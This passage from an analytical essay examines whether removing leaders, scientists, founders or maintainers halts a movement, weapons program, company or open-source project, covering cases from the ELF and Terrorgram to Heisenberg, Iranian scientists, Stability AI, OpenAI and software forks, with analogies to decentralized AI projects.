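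A small organization therefore did most of the damage on the list. Imitators did some of the rest, such as the teenagers who burned houses on Long Island after reading about the ELF. The Family also lacked the protection Beam had promised. Investigators persuaded one member to record conversations with the others, which worked only because he knew them.

The arrests are weak evidence of whether removing organizers stops a movement, because the Family had already broken up around 2001. The arrests did not end the use of the ELF's name. In 2008, someone burned several luxury houses near Seattle and left a banner with its initials. Garfinkel had predicted that the movement might go years without members until someone found its writings and acted on them.

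Terrorgram was a network of Telegram channels and chat groups that celebrated white supremacist killers and urged others to copy them. In October 2022, a 19-year-old shot two people dead outside a gay bar in Bratislava, Slovakia. GNET (2022), which publishes research on extremism and technology, described him as one of several lone attackers who followed Beam's blueprint. By his own account, he had drifted between ideologies online until 2019. But he thanked Terrorgram in his manifesto, and the network had organizers who produced guides and encouraged would-be attackers.

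Slovak police had arrested one of its leading figures five months before the shooting. According to American prosecutors, two people in the United States then took over, so this supposedly leaderless network had successive leaders. The authorities arrested them in September 2024. Much of the network then went quiet, but the effect of the arrests is hard to isolate because Telegram was also under pressure to remove extremist material. Defense One's *The Strategy of Violent White Supremacy Is Evolving* (2019) notes that repeatedly forcing extremist communities to change platforms tends to erode them without eliminating them.

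Clarke writes that decapitation is "not a viable tactic" against leaderless resistance. That is true by definition if nobody leads, but the police may first have to find out whether a movement that calls itself leaderless really has no leaders.

### The cost of being forced to decentralize

Critics often object that decapitation breaks a hierarchy into cells that are harder to defeat. Johnston found little evidence for either part of this claim. He considers it just as plausible that decentralizing weakens a group, because cells that cannot safely meet or communicate will struggle to organize large and sophisticated attacks. He does not test this hypothesis.

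The documents from bin Laden's house lend some support to the claim that decentralizing weakens a group. Under the threat of drone strikes, al-Qaeda reduced its communications and other activities, and its plans for attacks abroad stalled. But the strikes were also killing its specialists, so we can't tell from the documents how much of the damage came from decentralizing. Comparisons between groups would face a selection problem, since groups may decentralize mainly when they are already losing.

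A scattered movement may be harder to eliminate but less dangerous while it lasts. Even so, a single fire can do great damage. In August 2003, after the Family had broken up, somebody burned an apartment complex under construction in San Diego and left an ELF banner. The fire caused about $50 million in damage, roughly four times as much as at Vail.

### What scattered actors can do

Scattered actors can spread ideas, copy instructions and carry out attacks simple enough for one person. They can also keep a cause alive through long periods when nobody is active, because its texts and videos remain available. These tasks need little money and no agreement between participants.

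Scattered actors do much worse at work that has to continue for years or combine many people's skills. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed first proposed an attack with hijacked planes to bin Laden in 1996. Bin Laden turned it down, reportedly for lack of money, then approved a smaller version in 1999 after new funds arrived, and he chose the hijackers himself. A group of friends could have had the same idea but probably could not have found the money, pilots and training. Scattered actors also cannot govern territory, settle a dispute about strategy or agree to stop.

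Some of these limits come from secrecy. Beam's cells avoid one another because any contact might lead to arrest, whereas contributors to a lawful software project can spread out their work and still communicate.

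## Attacks on nuclear scientists: Germany and Iran

Building a nuclear weapon takes years and many people's skills, so governments have sometimes hoped to stop a rival's program by killing or capturing a few experts. Losing one of these experts is more like an AI project losing a developer than losing a militant commander is, because most of the victims did technical work and commanded nobody. But a nuclear program has a state behind it, which can pay for replacements and order people to carry on.

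### The plan to kidnap Heisenberg

The physicist Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, stayed in Germany during the Second World War and worked on its uranium project. In autumn 1942, two émigré physicists in the United States, Victor Weisskopf and Hans Bethe, discussed the danger that he might build a bomb for Hitler. Weisskopf then wrote to Robert Oppenheimer, who was leading theoretical work for the American bomb program, to propose kidnapping Heisenberg in Switzerland. Tobey (2020) describes what followed, relying mainly on a 1993 book by the journalist Thomas Powers.

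Officials ignored the idea at first. In September 1943 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark with a sketch from Heisenberg. Bohr thought it showed a weapon, but it was probably a reactor. Oppenheimer assured General Leslie Groves, the head of the American program, that the sketch did not show a workable bomb, but Groves decided to act anyway. By February 1944, officers of the OSS, the American wartime intelligence agency, were planning to seize Heisenberg in Switzerland, parachute with him into the Mediterranean and meet a submarine. They planned to kill him if the Germans were about to catch them.

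That plan came to nothing, but in November 1944 the OSS learned that Heisenberg would soon visit Zurich. It sent Moe Berg, a former professional baseball catcher, to hear him lecture on December 18. Berg carried a pistol and, in Tobey's account, was to act if Heisenberg gave evidence that Germany was close to completing a bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, any sign that the Germans were working on one would have been enough, a test that many more remarks could have met.

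The lecture was about the theory of particle collisions and had nothing to do with weapons. Berg heard nothing alarming and did not shoot. At a dinner later that week, Heisenberg lamented that Germany was going to lose the war, and the Americans lost interest in killing him.

This was a poor way to learn about a secret program, since Heisenberg was unlikely to discuss it in front of an audience in a neutral country. If Berg had misunderstood a remark and shot Heisenberg, historians might well have credited him with preventing a German bomb, even though Germany would have finished the war without one anyway.

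### What the Allies found in Germany

The Alsos mission, an Allied intelligence team, followed the advancing armies to find out how close Germany was to building a bomb. Its scientific leader was Samuel Goudsmit, a physicist who had been a friend of Heisenberg's. Before Berg went to Zurich, the team had found papers in Strasbourg suggesting that Germany probably had no bomb and could not build one, according to War History Online. In April 1945 it reached Heisenberg's last experimental reactor, in a cave at Haigerloch in southwestern Germany. The reactor had never sustained a chain reaction, which American scientists had achieved in December 1942.

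The British held Heisenberg and nine other German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, for six months from July 1945 and secretly recorded their conversations. The scientists at first refused to believe the news that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima. That evening Heisenberg gave a rough argument implying that a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can fuel one. About a week later he presented a better calculation that gave a much smaller figure.

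This suggests that he had not worked seriously on bomb design during the war. At least some people in Germany knew better, because a German army report in early 1942 had estimated that a bomb would need 10 to 100 kilograms of fuel.

The recordings are also an imperfect source. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022) reports that the British transcribed only the parts they thought important and reused the discs, and that most of the text survives only in English translation. The scientists also contradicted one another. One said they would have succeeded if they had all wanted Germany to win the war, and another called it absurd for him to speak for the rest.

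The historian Mark Walker's explanation is that German officials and scientists did not expect a bomb to be ready in time for a war they hoped to win quickly. According to Physics Today, most historians thought the transcripts confirmed this. In early 1942 the army gave up control of the project, and Germany never attempted the industrial effort that a bomb required. The American program employed roughly 130,000 people at its peak, while the German one remained a set of small research groups.

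Removing Heisenberg could therefore have stopped very little. Bethe said in 1993 that the kidnapping "may have made some sense" when he and Weisskopf suggested it, but not by 1944. It was already too late in 1942, because Germany had made its decision months before Weisskopf wrote his letter. Even the reactor work didn't depend entirely on Heisenberg. The physicist Kurt Diebner ran separate experiments, and his arrangement of uranium cubes worked better than the plates Heisenberg preferred.

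Oppenheimer was probably right that Heisenberg's position in German physics was "essentially unique". But Price's argument depends on a leader's importance to the organization, and a scientist can be very important to his field without being important to a particular project.

Historians still disagree about what Heisenberg wanted. Powers portrays him as a resister who denied Hitler the bomb, while Paul Lawrence Rose considered him morally equivalent to the worst Nazis. Walker found no conspiracy to withhold a bomb. If Powers is right, killing Heisenberg might have helped the German program by removing someone who was holding it back. Walker's view fits the evidence better, because the transcripts contain remarks that support both extremes and the 1942 decision can be explained without a secret resister.

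### Heavy water as a bottleneck

The Allies also attacked the program's supply of heavy water, in which the hydrogen atoms have an extra neutron. The Germans had chosen it as their moderator, the substance that a reactor running on natural uranium needs to slow neutrons without absorbing too many of them. Their main source was a plant at Vemork in occupied Norway.

In February 1943, Norwegian commandos trained in Britain blew up the plant's heavy-water equipment. Production resumed within months. American bombers attacked in November, and the Germans then decided to move the remaining stock to Germany. In February 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying much of it, killing 18 people, most of them Norwegian civilians.

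Heavy water was harder to replace than a physicist, because Germany had other people who could design reactor experiments but no other large source of heavy water. The Haigerloch reactor needed more heavy water than it had, so the sabotage probably delayed a working reactor. But it was not the reason Germany never built a bomb. A reactor was only an early step toward one, and Germany was not building the plants for the later steps.

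The shortage also depended on Germany's earlier choice of heavy water over pure graphite, the moderator the Americans used. The German physicist Walther Bothe had measured graphite and found that it absorbed too many neutrons, but his colleague Wilhelm Hanle showed that impurities were to blame. The army knew of Hanle's result and still chose heavy water, apparently because purifying enough graphite would have been too expensive. With more money, Germany might have avoided the shortage by switching to graphite. An AI project can similarly stall for lack of processors even if nobody leaves, unless its members find a method that needs fewer processors.

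### Nearly 100 cases

Attacks on weapons scientists continued after the war. In 1962, Israeli agents killed Heinz Krug, whose company obtained parts for Egypt's missile program, and reportedly threatened others working on it. In 1980, an unknown attacker beat Yahia El-Meshad, the head of Iraq's nuclear program, to death in a Paris hotel room.

In *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists* (June 2025), Jordan and Whitlark collected nearly 100 cases of attacks on nuclear scientists since 1944. At least four countries had targeted scientists from nine national programs, and the United States and Israel were allegedly responsible for the most attacks. Their conclusion is similar to Jordan's on militant groups. They think removing scientists may delay a program but is unlikely to end it, and could make a government want nuclear weapons more.

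Their total includes scientists whom states captured, threatened or injured, as well as those killed. In an earlier talk at NDISC, a security research center at the University of Notre Dame, Whitlark had counted 48 killings. The Allies captured many German scientists while Germany was collapsing, partly to use their expertise, so those cases are weak evidence on whether removing scientists stops a program backed by a functioning state.

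The small number of programs is a more serious limit. A hundred attacks on nine programs provide at most nine outcomes, and some of those had other obvious causes, such as Germany's defeat. Unlike the better studies of scientists' deaths and dismissals in ordinary research, Jordan and Whitlark's article also lacks a comparison group, such as similar programs that nobody attacked. A fuller study may include one, but Jordan's curriculum vitae still listed that study as work in progress in February 2026.

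### Iran from 2010 to 2020

Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers killed four Iranian scientists, three with bombs and one with a gun. Another bomb wounded Fereydoon Abbasi, who soon became head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization. Iran blamed Israel, the United States and Britain, which all denied involvement. Later accounts generally attribute the killings to Israel.

Iran more than doubled its number of installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, between early 2010 and late 2013. The killings did not stop this work, but they may have slowed it. Sanctions and a computer virus that damaged centrifuges were also slowing it, so the effect of the killings cannot be isolated from these totals. Some of the scientists killed also worked on other things.

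In November 2020, Israel killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh with a remotely operated machine gun. He had led Iran's earlier weapons research and founded SPND, a defense research organization that Western governments suspect of preserving the knowledge needed for a bomb. He seems much more likely than Heisenberg to have been indispensable, because he combined technical experience with authority over a program. But American intelligence agencies had concluded that Iran stopped its organized weapons program in 2003, so there may have been no active effort to build a bomb that his death could delay.

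Within days of Fakhrizadeh's killing, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring more enrichment and restricting international inspections. Iran began enriching uranium to 20 percent in January 2021 and to 60 percent that April, much closer to the roughly 90 percent typically used in weapons. Lawmakers had drafted the law before he died, and Iran was already expanding its program after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal. The killing therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it probably made the law easier to pass.

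Tobey had warned that killing scientists could make inspections harder. Inspectors need to know who works on a program and to interview them, but a government can refuse by saying that naming its scientists would expose them to assassins. A killing may therefore slow a program slightly while making its progress much harder to monitor.

### The wars of 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities on June 13, 2025, and openly killed scientists in the same operation, trying to remove a whole layer of experts at once. Jordan and Whitlark counted at least 14 deaths in the first days. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* (2025) later put the total at almost 20 and noted that many family members had died too. The dead included Abbasi and others who might have succeeded Fakhrizadeh.

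A second war began on February 28, 2026. *Before winding down the war* (Salem and Shalev, 2026) reports that Israeli and American strikes killed SPND's chairman in the first wave and its head of research, Ali Fouladvand, a month later. Fouladvand had survived an attack in June 2025 that killed his wife (Iran International, *Research chief of Iran suspected nuclear weapons program killed in airstrikes*, 2026). An Israeli security source told Salem and Shalev that Israel was also targeting laboratories, archives and "the ranks that could replace" the scientists.

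SPND still had a chairman and a head of research more than five years after losing its founder, so Iran could fill the organization's senior posts, though not necessarily with equally capable people. In Fox News' *Slain Iranian nuclear scientists raises alarm over uranium, expertise reaching black market*, Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, expects Iran to find successors but thinks the dead scientists' experience will be hard to replace. Weapons research is secret, so a newcomer can't learn all of it from published papers or by moving to another laboratory.

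Lamson adds that fear may make successors less willing to take part. But they may not be free to refuse. In Stanford FSI's *Hecker & Milani*, the nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker and the historian Abbas Milani point out that Iranian nuclear scientists have also faced intimidation and prison from their own government. Frightened scientists might also leave. In a report that Fox News quoted, Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association warned that some might sell their expertise to other states or groups, which would spread the danger even if Iran's program shrank.

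### How long was the delay?

Estimates of the delay vary, and none separates the effect of the scientists' deaths from other causes. After the June 2025 war, Israel's ambassador to France said the killings had set Iran's nuclear program back by a number of years, but his government had carried them out and had an interest in calling them effective. The Pentagon estimated that the attacks as a whole had delayed the program by one to two years.

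In April 2026, Nicole Grajewski, a nuclear researcher at Sciences Po in Paris, told Salem and Shalev that if the war stopped, Iran could theoretically make a rapid effort to build a weapon within one to two years. Calculating how much the attacks delayed Iran would also require knowing how long it would have taken before them, and those estimates ranged from weeks to years.

A delay to one person's work also may not delay the whole program. Suppose a bomb takes two years to design and its fuel takes three years to produce, and two teams do this work at the same time. If losing a scientist adds a year to the design, the bomb still takes three years. But if the fuel is ready before the design work starts, the same loss delays the bomb by a year.

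By 2025, Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, so the loss of weapons designers probably mattered more than it would have in 2010. Grajewski thinks Iran already knows enough to build a simple bomb if it can use its stockpile, so the loss may still have mattered less than whether Iran could still use the uranium. After the strikes, outsiders were unsure how easily Iran could reach it.

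Iran's government may not have been trying to build a bomb anyway. American intelligence agencies said they had no evidence that it was, and Grajewski calls building one "a matter of political will". As in Germany, the government's decision may have mattered more than the loss of any scientist. A decentralized AI project usually has no government to make that decision, so whether it continues depends more on its contributors' willingness.

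### Are scientists lawful targets?

The law of armed conflict applies only during an armed conflict. Outside one, human rights law prohibits arbitrary killing, which makes the killings of Iranian scientists before 2025 especially hard to justify. Once a conflict begins, a state may attack members of the enemy's armed forces, including those who work as scientists. Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Reactor* (2025) suggests that Fakhrizadeh may have been a member of Iran's armed forces but finds no confirmation that the scientists killed in June 2025 were. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE, by contrast, lists "military scientists" in the weapons program among the members of Iran's armed forces whom Israel attacked.

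Civilian scientists are protected from attack unless they take a direct part in hostilities, and they lose that protection only for as long as they do so. In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC, published guidance with three conditions for direct participation:

- The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects.
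- The act must cause the harm directly, or form an integral part of a military operation that does.
- The act itself must have the purpose of causing that harm to help one side and hurt the other. What the person privately wants does not matter.

The dispute is mainly about the second condition. The ICRC says the harm must follow in one causal step, and it gives scientific research and weapons design as examples of indirect participation. Years may pass between a calculation and an explosion, and many other people have to act in between. However, some of the experts consulted for the ICRC's guidance doubted whether scientists' protection from attack could hold in extreme cases, such as that of nuclear weapons experts in the Second World War.

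Michael Schmitt, who took part in those discussions, argues for a broader test in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025). He would ask how critical a person's work is to the use of force and how advanced the weapons program is. General research that turns out to be useful would not count. On the public evidence, he leans toward considering the June 2025 attacks lawful, but says he lacks the facts to decide. The American military lawyer Hays Parks had earlier argued that civilian scientists in key positions in a vital weapons program could be lawful targets.

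Völkerrechtsblog calls the American position a minority view and concludes that deliberately attacking the civilian scientists was a war crime. That conclusion fits the ICRC's guidance more closely. Schmitt's approach is also hard to apply, because an attacker has to judge how important a scientist's secret work is, and the Allies badly misjudged Heisenberg's. If a program can easily replace a scientist, it is hard to argue that the scientist's work was critical enough to remove their civilian protection.

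The law is clearer about people who might take over later. Just Security's *Expert Q&A* explains that a state may not attack future leaders until they join the armed forces or directly participate in hostilities. By the same reasoning, a state may not attack a civilian student or junior researcher just because they might one day replace a dead scientist.

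## Losing scientists and founders: deaths, departures and acquihires

Attacks on nuclear scientists have produced too few outcomes to measure how much an organization loses when it loses an expert. Economists have learned more by studying a political purge and thousands of early deaths in ordinary research and business. These losses had causes outside the organization, so they had little to do with whether it was already failing.

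### Scientists dismissed in Nazi Germany

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which employed most German professors. By the end of 1934, universities had dismissed about 13 percent of their chemists, 14 percent of their physicists and 18 percent of their mathematicians. Most of the dismissed mathematicians went abroad. Most of the few who stayed died in concentration camps or killed themselves.

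A department's losses depended on how many Jewish or politically suspect members it had. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians, while Munich lost none of its 9. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger 2009) uses this variation to compare scientists who stayed in affected departments with scientists elsewhere, before and after the purge. Its data cover the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all 33 German universities from 1925 to 1938.

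He found no evidence that scientists became less productive after losing colleagues in their own department, even excellent ones. But losing a coauthor of average quality reduced a scientist's output by about 13 percent in physics and 16.5 percent in chemistry, if the two had written together in the previous four years. Many of these coauthors worked at other universities, so a list of each department's staff would have been a poor way to predict whose output would fall. The abstract of the published version, *Peer effects in science* (2011), mentions only the finding about departments, so the coauthor estimates call for a little more caution.

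Doctoral students fared much worse than the dismissed professors' colleagues. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) followed 690 people who earned doctorates in mathematics between 1923 and 1938. The 41 mathematicians dismissed by 1934 made up 18 percent of the faculty but had produced 47 percent of its research, weighted by citations. Waldinger used the dismissals to estimate how a department's faculty quality, measured by citations, affected its students. The table shows the estimated effects of a fall in faculty quality of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much departments typically differ.

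| Outcome | Average student | Effect of the fall in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | 13 points lower |
| Became a full professor | 19% | 10 points lower |
| Work ever cited | 30% | 16 points lower |
| Lifetime citations | 11.2 | 6.3 fewer |

Each effect is more than half the average, and the citations cover work published up to 30 years after the doctorate. Established scientists already had their methods and contacts, while students were still learning from the people who left. The universities were also slow to replace those people, because they could appoint a successor to a dismissed chair holder only if the dismissed professor gave up his pension rights. Some of the harm to students therefore came from this succession rule.

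An AI project that loses an experienced member could likewise keep publishing but no longer train newcomers well. Counting its releases over the next year would not reveal the damage.

The purge also moved research from Germany to the United States. In 1934 the Nazi education minister asked the mathematician David Hilbert how mathematics was doing at Göttingen, and Hilbert answered that there was really none any more. But Richard Courant, whom Göttingen had dismissed, founded a mathematics institute at New York University.

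### When a star scientist dies

In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly, at an average age of 57. They followed 5,267 medical school faculty who had written papers with one of these stars, and matched almost all of them with similar scientists whose eminent coauthor was still alive. After the death, the collaborators' output, adjusted for journal quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent. The decline grew gradually, became statistically significant only after three or four years, and showed no sign of reversing.

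They also tested why collaborators suffered. Collaborators who worked on topics close to the star's lost more, which suggests that they missed the star's ideas. Collaborators of stars who sat on grant panels did not lose more, as they should have if stars had been helping them get grants. On average, collaborators had last published with the star nine years earlier. Waldinger found no effect among people whose joint work had lapsed, so the two studies differ on how long a collaboration continues to matter.

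*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined how the deaths of 452 star scientists affected their fields. About two-fifths of the deaths were sudden. The study compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had been active with similar subfields whose stars were alive. After the deaths, the stars' collaborators published less in these subfields, but other scientists published more. A 2015 version of the study put that increase at 8 percent on average, according to Organizations and Markets' *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (2015). The additional papers were unusually likely to be highly cited, and many came from people new to the subfield.

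Collaborators had written only about 11 percent of the papers in these subfields. Everyone else wrote about 89 of every 100, so an 8 percent increase in their output adds about seven papers. The collaborators' output would have to fall by nearly two-thirds to offset that. A subfield can therefore grow after a star's death even while the star's collaborators suffer lasting harm.

Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the star. Fewer outsiders entered fields where the star's collaborators could limit access to grants or journals. They also warn against applying their results to fields dominated by a few very large teams. Training a large AI model may resemble work in those fields, because a newcomer with a better idea still needs expensive processors.

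### When a founder dies

Founders matter far more to startups than star scientists do to their coauthors. In *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, Becker and Hvide (2022) studied nearly 1,500 founder deaths and found large, lasting declines in the startups' growth and profitability. Small startups were more likely to close. Larger ones mostly survived but sold about 60 percent less than they otherwise would have.

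Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?* describes a study of 73,000 Norwegian firms founded between 1999 and 2015, which defined an entrepreneur as anyone who owned at least 10 percent of a firm at the start. Firms more than eight years old also suffered a large and persistent drop in sales. An entrepreneur's death reduced a firm's chance of ranking in the top tenth for sales or employment by about 2.5 percentage points.

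An earlier version of the research, *Do entrepreneurs matter*, found that two years after a founder's death, the survival rate was about 20 percentage points lower than among comparable firms. Over four years, sales fell by 60 percent at firms that lost a majority owner, but jobs fell by only 17 percent. The researchers had expected a dip followed by a rebound, but found no rebound.

Becker and Hvide found that the death of a chief executive did much more harm to a young firm if that person had founded it than if they had been hired. The disruption that any sudden change of leadership might cause, even when the new leader is just as good, therefore does not explain the result by itself. A founder's death also passes a large block of shares to heirs, who may want to sell or close the business. But the effect was weaker when the founder had provided money without working at the firm, which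 suggests that the founder's work mattered as well as the shares.

Early employees can also be hard to replace. In *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023) studied about 25,000 American startups that had lost a member of their first-year team to a premature death. They counted the owner or the best-paid people present at the start as founders, and everyone else hired in the first year as early joiners. Losing one early joiner reduced employment by 8 percent and revenue by 12 percent, and neither had recovered after ten years. Firms that lost someone hired in the second year recovered within two or three years.

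Founders' deaths had a larger effect on whether firms survived. The gap in survival opened within about a year and did not widen over the next five. Choi and colleagues think first-year teams develop routines and unwritten knowledge that a replacement cannot easily acquire. If so, an AI project might depend heavily on a few early contributors who have no formal authority, particularly if nobody has written down how its training code works.

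### Stability AI and Black Forest Labs

People at AI companies usually leave by choice and can continue the same work elsewhere, as the history of Stable Diffusion shows. This model, which generates images from written descriptions, came out in August 2022 with open weights. It grew out of research at a German university, and Stability AI, a London startup, provided much of the computing power. Several of the researchers later joined the company.

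By March 2024 the main researchers had resigned from Stability. That month its founder, Emad Mostaque, stepped down as chief executive, saying he wanted to work on decentralized AI. The company was reportedly losing tens of millions of dollars a quarter and owed its computing suppliers about $100 million. New investors rescued it in June and appointed a new chief executive.

Stability released another image model that month, and users mocked the distorted human bodies it produced. The company conceded that the model had fallen short and published a better one in October. The departures may not have caused the bad release, since Stability had announced that generation of models in February, before the departures became public, and it was also short of money.

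In August 2024, some of the former Stability researchers launched a company, Black Forest Labs, along with an image generator called FLUX.1. Two of its three versions had open weights. The team had produced a strong competitor to Stability's models less than five months after the news of their resignations. In December 2025 the company raised $300 million at a valuation of $3.25 billion, and in January 2026 it released another set of open-weight models.

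Stability also survived the departures, and entered 2026 selling AI tools to music, games and advertising companies. But the capability no longer depended on the company. If Stability had closed in 2024, its former researchers could have continued at their new company, and anyone with a copy of Stable Diffusion could still have used it.

### Acquihires

An acquihire is a deal in which a company obtains a startup's staff, with or without buying the startup. In three prominent cases, the hiring company also paid for a license to the startup's technology:

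| Startup | Hired by | Who moved | Reported payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft, March 2024 | Two of three founders and most of the staff | $650 million |
| Character.AI | Google, August 2024 | Both founders and about a fifth of the staff | $2.7 billion |
| Windsurf | Google, July 2025 | The chief executive, a co-founder and some researchers | $2.4 billion |

Inflection had trained its own large models and offered a chatbot called Pi. After the deal, it hired a new chief executive and turned to selling AI to businesses, which it was still doing at the start of 2026. Pi remained available, but Inflection stopped competing with the largest developers. Its former staff formed the core of a new Microsoft division, which released its own large language model in August 2025. Britain's competition regulator treated the hiring as a merger, even though Microsoft had not bought the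 company, and then cleared it.

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, kept its product and most of its employees, and it had about 20 million monthly users in 2025. But it stopped training large models from scratch and began adapting open models made by others. One of its founders became a technical leader of Google's Gemini models. The company's later troubles had little to do with his absence. Families sued over harm to children who had used the chatbots, and in November 2025 the company barred minors from open-ended chats. In January 2026, the company and Google agreed to settle several of the lawsuits.

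Windsurf made a program that helps people write code. Three days after Google hired its leaders, a startup called Cognition agreed to buy the rest of the company, including the product and about 250 employees. Within weeks, Cognition dismissed 30 of those employees and offered the rest buyouts. Cognition was still developing the product at the start of 2026. Google released a rival coding program in November 2025 with help from the people it had hired.

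All three products survived the loss of the people who had led their development. Research was affected more. Inflection and Character.AI both stopped trying to build the most advanced models, though training them had become so expensive that both companies might have stopped anyway. A researcher who recorded only whether each startup still existed would find no effect in either case.

After the startups gave up the work, it continued at companies with far more money and processors, but the new employers decided what to do with it. Former Inflection staff now work on Microsoft's priorities, and outsiders can't be sure that the research they had planned at Inflection continued. An acquihire may therefore preserve people's skills while ending a particular project.

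### OpenAI in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board said he had not been consistently candid with it. OpenAI's president resigned in protest, and the company went through two interim chief executives in three days. Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join him there unless the board resigned. By November 22, OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back under a mostly new board.

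The board could legally remove Altman but could not make the staff accept his removal. In Weber's terms, the staff's loyalty did not pass to the new chief executive along with the office. Many employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, might have collapsed. The letter therefore does not show how many of them thought the company needed Altman to do good research.

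The episode also doesn't show what OpenAI would have become without Altman, because he was away for only five days. It does show that a threat to a company doesn't necessarily threaten its capability. If most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, which already had processors and rights to much of OpenAI's technology, OpenAI might have collapsed while its people continued similar work there. The move would still have delayed that work, and some employees might have gone elsewhere.

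OpenAI later lost several senior people who had taken part in these events. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, left in May 2024, and its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, left that September. Each founded a new AI company. OpenAI continued to release leading models, and Altman still runs it in 2026.

### Alibaba's Qwen team

Qwen is a family of models, many with open weights, from the Chinese company Alibaba. In March 2026 the team's technical lead, Lin Junyang, announced that he was stepping down. Other members left around the same time, amid reports that Alibaba was reorganizing the team. Alibaba's chief executive accepted Lin's resignation, told staff that the company would continue to publish open models, and set up a group of executives to coordinate the work. The head of the team's parent laboratory stayed in his post.

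Alibaba released new Qwen models in April, some of them with open weights, so the team could still finish and publish a model. But much of the work must have been under way before Lin left. The effect on star scientists' collaborators took three or four years to become clear. Even if AI research moves several times faster, a release one month after he left reveals little about the long-term effect.

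Qwen also had an owner that could assign new managers and keep paying for processors. A volunteer AI project may have no one who can do either. Qwen's survival is therefore better evidence about teams inside large companies than about projects that depend on their members' consent.

### Why departures are weak evidence

**Failing companies lose people.** Employees often leave because the money is running out or a rival is ahead. Stability's troubles may have caused some of the departures that people later blamed for them. This is the counterfactual problem again, and it makes the effect of losing someone look larger than it is. Studies of deaths largely avoid it.

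**Acquihires remove whole teams.** Inflection lost most of its staff at once, so its change of direction overstates the harm a company would suffer from losing one person. But the payments make the loss look less harmful, because a startup that receives hundreds of millions of dollars has a financial cushion that a project would lack if its coordinator fell ill. People who move together also keep their shared habits and unwritten knowledge, so an acquihire probably understates how much the work would suffer if they scattered.

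**People who leave keep working.** Evidence from departures therefore understates how much a capability would suffer from a loss that ends someone's work. Open image generation continued partly because the researchers who left Stability kept working on it. Had they all retired, others would have had to catch up with them. But the same evidence can overstate the threat to a company's survival, because people who leave, unlike those who die, may start a rival company and hire away the staff.

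**People choose when to leave.** Someone who resigns can finish a model and train a successor first. Companies also try hardest to keep the people they cannot replace, so those who leave may be easier to replace than those who stay. For both reasons, the effects of resignations understate the harm that a sudden loss would do.

Stories of troubled AI startups probably exaggerate how much damage a single departure does to a company, because these companies often had money problems or lost several people at once. The stories probably also understate how much a death would set back the work, because almost everyone who left went straight to a well-funded employer.

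## Forks and succession when open-source maintainers leave or are removed

When maintainers leave an open-source project, other people can take over the original or start a fork. Researchers have measured how often this works. Their results are a closer guide to decentralized AI projects than evidence from militant groups, because contributors to both kinds of project can leave freely and their work stays public.

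### What a fork copies and what it leaves behind

If a project uses the version-control program Git, a fork copies the full history of changes along with the code, so a newcomer can look up who changed a line and often why. The public license carries over too, and a maintainer who leaves generally can't withdraw it from copies already published.

A fork lacks the original's name, money, website, servers and passwords for publishing on a package registry, the online catalog from which other programs download the software. Robles and González-Barahona (2012), in *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks*, add that Git does not copy mailing lists or records of known bugs. Users' trust doesn't transfer automatically either. A program that downloads the original every night will keep doing so until somebody changes it to use the fork.

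On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, "fork" often means only a personal copy made to propose a change. For *Mind the Gap* (2026), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues collected 5.8 million forks of 2,000 popular projects. Only 3,820 had at least ten stars (GitHub's version of a "like"), a change within the past year and at least 100 changes of their own. A project with thousands of forks may therefore have nobody ready to take it over.

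### From a missing maintainer to a working successor

Suppose thousands of programs use a library with one maintainer, and she stops answering messages in January. At first nobody knows whether she has quit or is just busy. Bug reports pile up. By summer, a programmer whose employer relies on the library has fixed several bugs in a private copy and offers to take over as maintainer.

If a maintainer leaves and a second person can publish releases, that person can give access to a programmer who has written fixes. Users receive the fixes in their next routine update and may never notice the change. If nobody else has access, the programmer can ask the registry to transfer the project's name. The main registries for Python and JavaScript have procedures for this, but *Dumb Ways for an Open Source Project to Die* reports that they routinely take longer than forking and renaming the project.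 Registries have good reason to be careful, because whoever controls the name can send code to everyone who installs updates automatically. A contributor to XZ Utils, a compression tool, spent years earning the maintainer's trust and used it to insert a back door, which another programmer discovered in 2024.

The programmer may therefore start a fork under a new name. Publishing it is fairly easy, but every project that uses the old library has to switch to the new one and check that everything still works, and many never do. Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues found in *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem* that abandonment was common among widely used packages on npm, the JavaScript registry, and that projects relying on them often did not respond. According to *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software Package*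 (2024), abandoned npm packages directly affected hundreds of thousands of projects, most of which never removed or replaced them. Projects were more likely to act if someone had publicly announced that the package was abandoned.

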